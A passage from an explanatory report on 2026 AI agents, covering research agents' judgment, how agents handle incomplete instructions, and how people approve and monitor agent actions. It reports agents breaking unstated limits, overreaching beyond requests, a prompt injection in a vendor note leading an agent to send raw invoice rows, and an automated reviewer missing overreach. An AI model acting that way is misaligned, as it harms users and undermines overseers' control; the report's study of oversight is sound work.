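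There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, which could have pushed them toward negative results. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became too committed to early conclusions.

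Another objection came from a reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay about the test. Budgeting time, deciding when to stop exploring and judging when work is good enough could all depend on the harness as much as on the model, so a better harness might fix the problems with them. Kirgis and colleagues had already partly addressed this by repeating the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. Like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, but it did find and use a dataset with real changes in it, while the first agent had mostly avoided such data. The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but the researchers put less work into the second harness, and nobody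 has shown what a harness built for this kind of research could do.

Two papers from October suggest that harnesses can fix at least part of the problem. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that research agents often get stuck near their early ideas. Its remedy is to copy the agent into several parallel runs that keep its files but start with an empty conversation, then continue from the run that scores best. Over 13 long research and engineering tasks, this improved the average normalized score by 66% compared with a single run on the same computing budget. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) reports gains of up to 39% over a single agent from regularly discarding the history of past attempts and restarting from the best result.

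Both methods need a score to identify the best attempt, and someone must first decide what the score measures. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, which they call a shadow evaluation, the closest thing to a score was the AI reviews. People can't yet use such reviews to pick the best attempt with much confidence. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but every draft was bad, so it's unknown whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.

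### Mathematics problems that people had posed

OpenAI's mathematics in the fall of 2026 needed far less human input. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The published results therefore cover roughly 9% of the problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026).

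A short command was enough because mathematicians had already identified the problems, judged them worth solving and stated them exactly. They also agreed on what would count as a solution, and a proof can be checked without asking anyone what they wanted. OpenAI could therefore let the model fail on most of the list and lose little except computing time. The owner of the bicycle shop couldn't have an agent try 4,000 possible improvements to her business and work out afterwards which 372 had succeeded.

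The model must have done more than carry out instructions. A person who proves an open conjecture has to pick approaches, drop the ones that fail and sometimes invent new ones, and the model must have done something similar. This is evidence that AI can sometimes be creative and change direction. It seems to do both much better when it can tell whether an attempt has failed. A gap in a proof means the attempt has failed, but an agent can still write up the result of a dull experiment on a small dataset.

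However, the two results are hard to compare directly. The mathematics came from a newer, unreleased model, while the shadow evaluation used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the difference could be that one model was better. Success also meant different things in the two studies. Solving 9% of thousands of problems is a strong result in mathematics, but Kirgis and colleagues tried only two questions, and an agent with the same success rate on open-ended questions would most likely have failed both.

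### Agents that pick their own questions

Some researchers have let agents choose what to study, though usually within limits that people set. The largest example is a twelve-week experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that people set up the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Within those topics, the agents produced 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal.

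The agents were careful about their results. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files, and 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory posted corrections to their own claims before their studies came out. But Maier reports few new ideas from the agents, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance.

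Readers can use a ledger to check whether a number is right, but not whether it was worth having. The setting may also have held the agents back. Most of the experiments used language models of at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so that anyone could check the results by running the code. This was sensible, but it ruled out many of the questions that researchers at large AI companies would find most interesting.

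Choosing a good problem also depends on what others have chosen. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, worries that agents will duplicate one another's projects in AI safety. Fantl's team ran about 5,300 agents on six Claude and GPT models and told each to find a research direction. The team placed a letter of advice on avoiding crowded topics among the agents' search results, and tried about 50 versions to see which ones agents would open and follow. The team had earlier found that a short set of instructions can reduce duplication, so this weakness looks fairly easy to correct. But avoiding crowded topics is only part of picking a good one, because some topics are uncrowded because they are dull.

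Other projects judge agents' choices only by the finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues describe AI Scientist-v2, which generates its own ideas, tests them and writes them up. Three of its papers went through blind review at a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues don't find this kind of evidence very convincing, because developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and because reviewing is erratic. Experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

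Automated reviewers are not safe judges either. In ResearchArena, the test in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents come up with an idea, then plan, experiment and write. The paper concludes that one of its judges, an AI tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own. Kirgis and colleagues had a similar experience with the tool, which recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the experts later rejected. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

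Scores for finished papers reflect both the choice of question and the quality of the work. A reviewer might give the same score to a paper that answers an important question badly and one that answers a trivial question well. Testing whether agents choose good questions would require experts to rate the questions before anyone worked on them, without knowing whether an agent or a person proposed each one.

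### A limit of agents or a habit of people

The argument that problem choice is a lasting limit rests mainly on the shadow evaluation and the 936 agents. In both, agents did competent technical work but fell short on judgment or novelty. Lemire (2026) makes a related argument in *Research is not being disrupted*, which counts asking new questions as part of research. By that definition, a system that answers questions people have posed does only part of the job.

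The evidence for a weakness in 2026 is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting limit. Mathematics had looked like a domain that needed human insight, and clearing agents' history already makes them less likely to stick to early ideas. The shadow evaluation also left out Claude Fable 5, the strongest model its researchers could name, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. If those models still abandon good ideas after a few hours, the case for a lasting limit will be stronger.

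On the other reading, agents choose few problems because people have not yet asked them to. Scientists' requests to chatbots give this some support. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring directions. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They seem happy to take suggestions but prefer to make the final choice. All three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and the study covers chat rather than agents. Still, the pattern matches what the reviewers saw in the shadow evaluation, where the agents' opening ideas were the best part.

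According to IFP, a US policy think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 stating that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. The signatories have seen unreleased systems, and their forecast may be right. But full automation would have to include deciding what to work on, and planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents wrote a month later.

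Neither reading fits every part of the job. Some of what looks like poor judgment is missing information, and the shop's agent might need only a scan of the supplier's letter to pick the right job. Other choices depend partly on what somebody wants, such as how the shop's owner wants to run her business. She could reasonably keep the decision whether to spend the winter on customer records or the booking form, even if an agent were better at predicting the profits from each. The same goes for a company deciding whether to pause a dangerous model. In the 2026 tests, agents most clearly lacked the ability to tell, without a score, whether a line of work was still worth pursuing, which is only one part of choosing problems.

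How much leaving these decisions to people slows the work depends on how often they come up. Kapoor and Narayanan point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a process. If agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If choosing problems and judging progress take up 20% of a research project, and agents do the other 80% a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about 4.8 times faster. In the mathematics, by contrast, a model made thousands of attempts from one list of problems, so the human share of the time was probably tiny.

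Open-ended research is closer to the first case, because every few experiments raise the question of whether to go on. In a survey of over 600 scientists, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so a wrong choice about which to pursue now sets them back more.

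## What agents do with incomplete instructions

When people describe a problem to an agent, they almost always leave something out. To turn the bicycle shop owner's one-line request into a plan, the agent needs details that she didn't give, such as the date format, what counts as a duplicate, and what should happen to the old table.

The agent can fill each gap from context, from habit or by asking. Context includes the prompt and anything the agent can reach with its tools, such as a settings file that might give the new database's address. Habits come from training. A model trained on many programs may well treat a shared phone number as a sign of a duplicate, because programmers often do. If neither context nor habit fills the gap, the agent can ask the owner.

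The command that merges records by phone number looks the same in the agent's loop whether the owner asked for that rule or the model supplied it. An agent can make a guess visible by stating it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of agents that write research reports by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and continues, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap. The owner could read a sentence such as "I treated records with the same phone number as one customer" in a few seconds, but it would help her only if she read it while she could still undo the merge.

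### Four kinds of gap

A gap can be a missing fact, an ambiguous goal, an unstated limit or a conflict between records.

A fact is missing when the agent needs a value that nobody supplied. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define how short a quick stop is. In the shop, each blank marketing field is a missing fact of this kind, because the customer either agreed to receive email or didn't.

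A goal is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings. People who ask about "countries in the Middle East" have different lists in mind, and "remove duplicates" could mean removing records with the same phone number or records of the same person.

When a limit is unstated, the instructions cover what the agent should produce but not what it must leave alone. For example, a shop owner would never want an agent to send test emails to real customers, but she may not think to forbid it.

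Records conflict when two sources can't both be right. Trinh and colleagues describe a question about statistics for schools in northern California that lists schools in the south. Similarly, a shop's old database and its repair tickets might have different addresses for the same customer.

Some of these gaps are easier to notice than others. A missing value often holds up the work; a program that filters pit stops, for example, needs a number. The agent will notice a conflict only if it reads both sources. It may never notice an unstated limit, because it can finish the job without knowing the limit.

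### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability *q*, wrong work costs *C*, and a question costs *c*. A right guess costs nothing, so guessing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*. Asking costs *c* whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *q*)*C* > *c*

Suppose the owner would need 60 minutes to repair the effects of a wrong rule for duplicates, and 5 minutes to answer a question. If the agent's guess has an 80% chance of being right, the expected repair time is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, so it should ask. At 95%, the expected repair time is only 3 minutes, so it should proceed. The break-even point is just under 92%.

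A long job involves many guesses, though. If an agent makes ten independent guesses, each with a 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. If the owner loses the same 60 minutes whether one guess is wrong or several are, the expected loss is about 24 minutes. Answering ten separate questions would take her 50 minutes, so the agent still shouldn't interrupt her ten times. But if she could answer all ten in one message in 15 minutes, asking would be better.

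*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the same principle in words: an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The drawbacks it counts are the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the user's loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. It leaves combining these into one calculation to future work.

In practice, *q* is the hardest number to estimate. An agent that thinks it is 95% likely to be right, when the true figure is 80%, will skip a question that was worth asking. *C* also varies widely. If the agent sends a newsletter to 400 people who never agreed to it, the shop could easily need ten hours to handle the apologies and complaints. *C* is then 600 minutes, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 99% sure.

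*C* also grows during a run as the agent builds more work on its guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) criticizes existing ways of training agents to ask questions for assuming that an answer is equally useful at any point. The owner's answer about couples is much more useful before the merge than after.

### What Claude Code stops to ask

In the February 2026 study by Anthropic, 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. Another 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 12% to request credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before an action. The figures come from a sample of 500,000 completed turns, and the categories don't cover every stop.

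Only the 13% is clearly about incomplete instructions. Some of the choices between approaches may also have depended on something the user hadn't said, so the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 48%.

In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks got harder. Summaries sometimes apply "more than twice" to the comparison between questions and interruptions, but the study's main text gives no ratio for it.

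Anthropic takes the rise as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Users can also have Claude present a plan first, which may affect how often it stops. A bigger problem is that these records contain only the questions Claude asked, not the guesses it made part of the work without telling anyone. To measure how often agents miss gaps in instructions, researchers create the gaps themselves so that they know where they are.

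### Tests that remove information

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, started with tasks that agents could already do. They had a language model delete one or two pieces of information from each set of instructions, producing 285 incomplete versions. Agents tried each version three times without being able to ask questions and three times with a tool for questioning a simulated user, another language model that knew the deleted details. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

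| Tasks and model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Tool use, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Tool use, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
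| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Scores drop from the first column of results to the next partly because of how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that several models could solve with full instructions, and for half of the tool-use versions they picked deletions that had made every trial run fail. The effect of allowing questions is more informative. It was large for agents that used the tool for asking them and close to zero for agents that rarely did.

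Agents that rarely asked questions didn't always do worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never asked about the software repairs, yet without questions it scored ten points higher than GPT-5.2. A program contains a lot of evidence about what its developers wanted, and Sonnet may have been better at finding it.

Trinh and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested agents on 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps whose answers are not in the files and would be very hard to guess. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". With complete information, four models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to work out for themselves what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On the software tasks, they solved 67% to 85% with complete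 information and 1% to 9% when they had to work out what to ask.

Agents usually failed to find the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the databases, where it resolved 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14%. On software, no model reached 40%. A task succeeds only if the agent resolves every gap in it, so an agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four about 13% of the time.

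These scores overstate how much failing to ask hurts results in ordinary work, where a sensible guess is often right, because Trinh and colleagues excluded any task that agents could pass more than 5% of the time without asking. The share of gaps that agents found is a better measure of whether they notice missing information.

Agents can't solve this by asking all their questions at the start. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the question tool but no access to the databases, and the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only when the agent looked at the data. Similarly, the shop's agent can't ask about couples until it has found two people who share a phone number.

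In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gaps in instructions. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with something vague or missing. They ran each version three times with every pairing of four harnesses and five models (two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6, plus GLM-5.3), for a total of 20,160 runs. They use "context" to mean details such as which file or data source to use.

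| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal absent | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context absent | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits absent | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to finish, which someone would notice. When the context was vague, they used about 70% more tokens than with complete instructions, probably because they searched through possible sources. When nobody stated the limits, agents finished just as often but broke those limits nearly every time.

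The zero in the last row is less bad than it looks, because Huang and colleagues scored agents against rules that nobody had told them, in an environment stocked with tools that the rules forbade. A new employee could fail the same test. The result still shows that training hadn't given these agents habits that made up for the missing rules, and that the finished work gave no sign of a problem.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. This generously assumes that one question would recover all the missing information. Even so, when the instructions left out limits, the estimated success rate rose from zero to only 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about the limits.

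The estimate also reverses the order of the two goal conditions. Success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is absent, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% when it is vague. Pu and colleagues noticed something similar in a smaller comparison. A vague phrase like "the file" could lead an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while leaving the detail out entirely made it more likely to ask. If this holds generally, a vague detail can do more harm than a missing one, at least when the user is available to answer.

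A model's results with complete instructions were also a poor predictor of its results with incomplete ones. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth on average with incomplete ones.

### What real requests leave out

Deleting details from instructions on purpose shows how agents react to gaps, but not what people actually leave out. Two benchmarks built from records of real use give some idea of this, mostly through the repairs their requests needed.

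*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives 281 tasks from 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organization used OpenClaw. The original messages often relied on files on the user's computer and on earlier parts of the conversation. A message such as "now do the same for the other one" makes sense only to the person who sent it and to an agent that has followed the session. Lv and colleagues rewrote each message to stand alone and rebuilt the files around it. They also had to construct a test for success, and dropped requests that had no checkable result.

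The paper doesn't report how many requests were too vague to use. One filtering step cut 40,713 sessions to 6,995 by removing unclear requests along with duplicates, greetings and messages that contained secrets. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of the final tasks, so even it failed about a third of them after someone had completed the instructions.

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew the 200 tasks in *DuMateBench* from sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform. They merged the messages into one instruction where a user had refined a request over several, and discarded tasks whose ambiguity they couldn't resolve. Agents in this test therefore start with requirements that the original user may have worked out only after seeing a first attempt. For this reason, both benchmarks probably understate how much agents depend on people.

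DuMateBench does keep one kind of gap, because real folders contain old drafts and contradictory files. In one experiment, Niu and colleagues added more clutter, such as outdated versions and conflicting figures, and ran Claude Opus 4.8 in five harnesses. At the highest level of clutter, scores fell by 20 points in the Hermes harness, nearly 19 in Claude Code and less than 2 in DuMate. The comparison may favor DuMate, since all the tasks came from its own users.

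Some of the errors in DuMateBench were unnecessary guesses. In one task, the user wanted an investor report that agreed with a set of supplied documents. The agent wrote that shares traded in lots of 2,000, but the documents gave 2,500. The agent could have found the correct figure there without asking the user. Niu and colleagues examined 50 failed runs from each of two agents, Claude Code and DuMate. Losing track of a requirement or of the context was the main cause of failure in 36% of the Claude Code runs and 14% of the DuMate runs.

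How well agents perform also depends on who makes the request. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 74 web tasks and used a language model to rewrite each one in the voice of four different people, such as a domain expert or a retired person with little technical experience. That language model also answered the agent's questions in character. The nine models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met on average 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones.

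Things people left unsaid caused only a minority of that loss. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 cases in which an agent did worse with a person's version. In 60% of them, the agent worked on the requirements the person raised but got at least one wrong. In 17%, the agent lost points solely because the person never mentioned something. In another 11%, the person had asked the agent to stop for a review or leave the last step to them, and the automatic checker counted it as a failure when the agent did so.

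This helps balance the results of the experiments with deleted information, which researchers designed so that nearly every failure would come from a gap in the instructions. In more ordinary requests, carrying out what the user did say seems to be the larger problem, and asking more questions wouldn't solve it. The balance varies by user, with unspoken requirements causing 23% of the losses for simulated older users and 6% for simulated experts. Li and colleagues caution against applying these differences to real groups of people, since their personas may contain stereotypes.

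### Needless questions

An agent could avoid silent guesses by asking about everything, but its user would soon give up on it. Trinh and colleagues therefore measure both recall (*R*), the share of gaps that the agent resolves, and precision (*P*), the share of its questions that target a real gap. They combine the two into one score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either one is low. An agent that resolved four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would have a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and a score of about 15%. In their tests, precision ranged from 26% to 57%, so at the low end nearly three in four questions did not target a real gap.

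Models differ in whether they tend to ask too many questions or too few. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the attempts in which agents asked something. The review found excessive questions in 38% of these attempts for GPT-5.2 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but found that Gemini 3 Flash more often failed to ask what it needed to. On a set of simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of attempts and gained only 6.5 percentage points from the answers.

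The reviewing model also marked agents down for packing several questions into one, which was the most common fault. That criticism is fair if the user can't tell what to answer. But a clear list may be less work for the user than several interruptions, as in the example with ten guesses.

Requiring agents to ask a question doesn't help much either. Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra with an instruction to ask at least once before acting, and the share of requirements it met in people's versions of the instructions moved from 43.4% to 42.1%. When the agent had the original instructions for tasks such as sending an email, the forced question lowered its score from 58% to 47%. That drop reflects the test more than the agent, because the simulated user answered with new demands, and an agent that followed them failed the original test. The result for people's versions is harder to dismiss.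 It is also consistent with the main experiment, where agents could choose whether to ask, and only 24% of their 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

### Changing when agents ask

The simplest change is to tell the agent how available the user is. Pu and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks. One version of the prompt described a user who was sitting beside the agent and didn't want it to guess. The agent asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and the answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points. Another version described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. With that prompt, the agent asked 124 questions and its average progress rose by 16.7 points.

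The rule for asking gives a rough idea of which setting was better. At 5 minutes each, the 142 extra questions would take about 12 hours of the user's time. If completing a task saves the user 60 minutes and partial progress saves a proportional share, the additional 8.9 points over 300 attempts would save nearly 27 hours. For these tasks, the agent that asked more questions would save time overall unless each question took more than about 11 minutes of the user's time. Interrupting a busy executive might well take that long.

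How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents running in the NullClaw harness asked in 27% of the runs with incomplete instructions, while the same models asked in only 9% to 11% of runs in the other three harnesses. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked most often when the harness made it write an explicit plan first. A plausible reason is that writing down a step like "merge duplicates" raises the question of what counts as a duplicate.

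Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. Early systems, such as the coding assistant in *Curiosity by Design* (2025), added clarification as a separate stage. That assistant checks whether a request is too vague and then generates questions before it answers. In user studies, people preferred it to ordinary assistants. More recent work trains the model on the results of its questions. The model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) learned to favor questions that are relevant to the task and that a user could answer. On incomplete software tasks, it matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

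Asking fewer questions is an improvement only if the agent still asks when it should. *CLEAT* (2026) tests this with a mix of vague and complete instructions. Its trained model asked questions about 86% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask for 84% of all the instructions. Other methods that asked at similar rates made noticeably worse decisions, so counting an agent's questions is a poor way to judge it.

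Training the model to ask questions before it starts work doesn't address gaps that appear later, as most did in the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model (32 billion parameters) to ask questions while it worked, and rewarded it for both recall and precision. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on one of the two fields also helped in the other. This suggests the model learned something general about recognizing what it can't find out alone. But its questions went to a program that always had the answer and replied at once. Real users may be slow, unsure or mistaken, and training with such a program could teach an agent to expect too much of them.

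For now, users can compensate by stating what agents are least likely to ask about. Huang and colleagues recommend starting with limits on which actions the agent may take and which data it may use, then describing the required result. The shop's owner could add "don't contact customers, and keep the old table until I've checked the new one". She won't think of every limit in advance, and her next chance to enforce one she forgot is when the agent is about to act.

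## Approving and watching an agent's steps

Suppose the shop's agent is about to break a limit that the owner forgot to write down, and the harness shows her the prompt "Allow the agent to run python3 merge.py?" To answer sensibly, she needs to know what the program does, which records it will change and whether she could undo the changes, but the prompt includes none of this. She also has to remember what she asked the agent to do, which may be hard forty minutes into the job.

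### What an approval prompt shows

Harnesses usually ask users to approve commands, but users care about what those commands will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was that an approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

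Even an accurate and complete description of an agent's next action may not give a person enough information to judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A vendor's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file could see the problem.

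Hossain and colleagues tested what helps by having 80 volunteers judge requests from a simulated agent. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
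| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last display added no facts to the log but connected those already there in a sentence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. This may have helped further, but the estimate is also consistent with no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

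The last display also needs software that can work out the combined effect. In a separate test, the software detected 89% of 120 violations, and a user would get no warning of the rest.

Better prompts also take longer to read. The shop's agent made 150 tool calls in its 40-minute unattended run. If the owner had needed to approve each one, at 33 seconds per call, it would have taken her 83 minutes.

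Developers seem to want much of the information that short prompts leave out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fit the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The researchers also point out that a refusal is ambiguous. If the owner refuses to let the agent run merge.py, she might object to that program or to merging records by phone number at all. If the agent assumes she objects only to the program, it could write another that does the same thing.

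Users may not know which actions they are approving. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most asked for approval often, and the main alternative was automatic review that users could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions for that browser. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date. A user who sees frequent prompts could easily assume that the agent always asks before acting.

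### How many bad actions people catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97% in August. The company suspects that many users click through by reflex. This is known as approval fatigue, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are paying attention. If 97% of the requests were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. To find out, researchers need to include requests they know are bad.

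Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it, using 1,053 paid testers who were programming in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

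People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions.

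| Test | Who approved each action | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a whole session | 14% |

One likely reason for the gap is that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's test. People who see a bad request every few minutes learn to look for them, while Anthropic's testers saw a long run of harmless ones and were busy with other work. Real use is more like Anthropic's test in this respect. But the testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. The 14% is probably a poor estimate for any particular group of users, but it shows that a prompt can fail most of the time even when the danger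 is plainly visible.

How often people approve bad requests also depends on which requests count as bad. In Yan's study, 88% of those asked to approve each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. People probably welcomed some of the "overreach" they approved.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. A second group in Yan's study wrote standing rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then received about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Part of this difference arises because people who chose "never" weren't asked. But the rule-writers blocked less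 overreach overall, about 40%, so that can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. They felt no less in control than the other participants. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

To address fatigue, Anthropic offers auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's steps. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, which is far better than a distracted person. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the commands were obvious. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the model missed 17%, usually because it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic advised against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Nobody has published a comparison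 between auto mode and careful human reviewers.

### Approving a plan and watching the work

People pay more attention to plans than to single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants, and it comes before the agent has done anything that needs undoing. Plans may also contain more to disagree with.

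A person who reviews an agent's plan can catch a wrong approach, but not a later departure from the plan or a problem that appears only once the work has begun. The shop's owner might approve the plan "merge duplicates after comparing names", and the agent might then write a program that compares only phone numbers. She would have to check the program or its results to find out.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, occasionally watched it run and reviewed the result. They put a lot of effort into plans, and several then treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, including one who said, "I just look at the plan".

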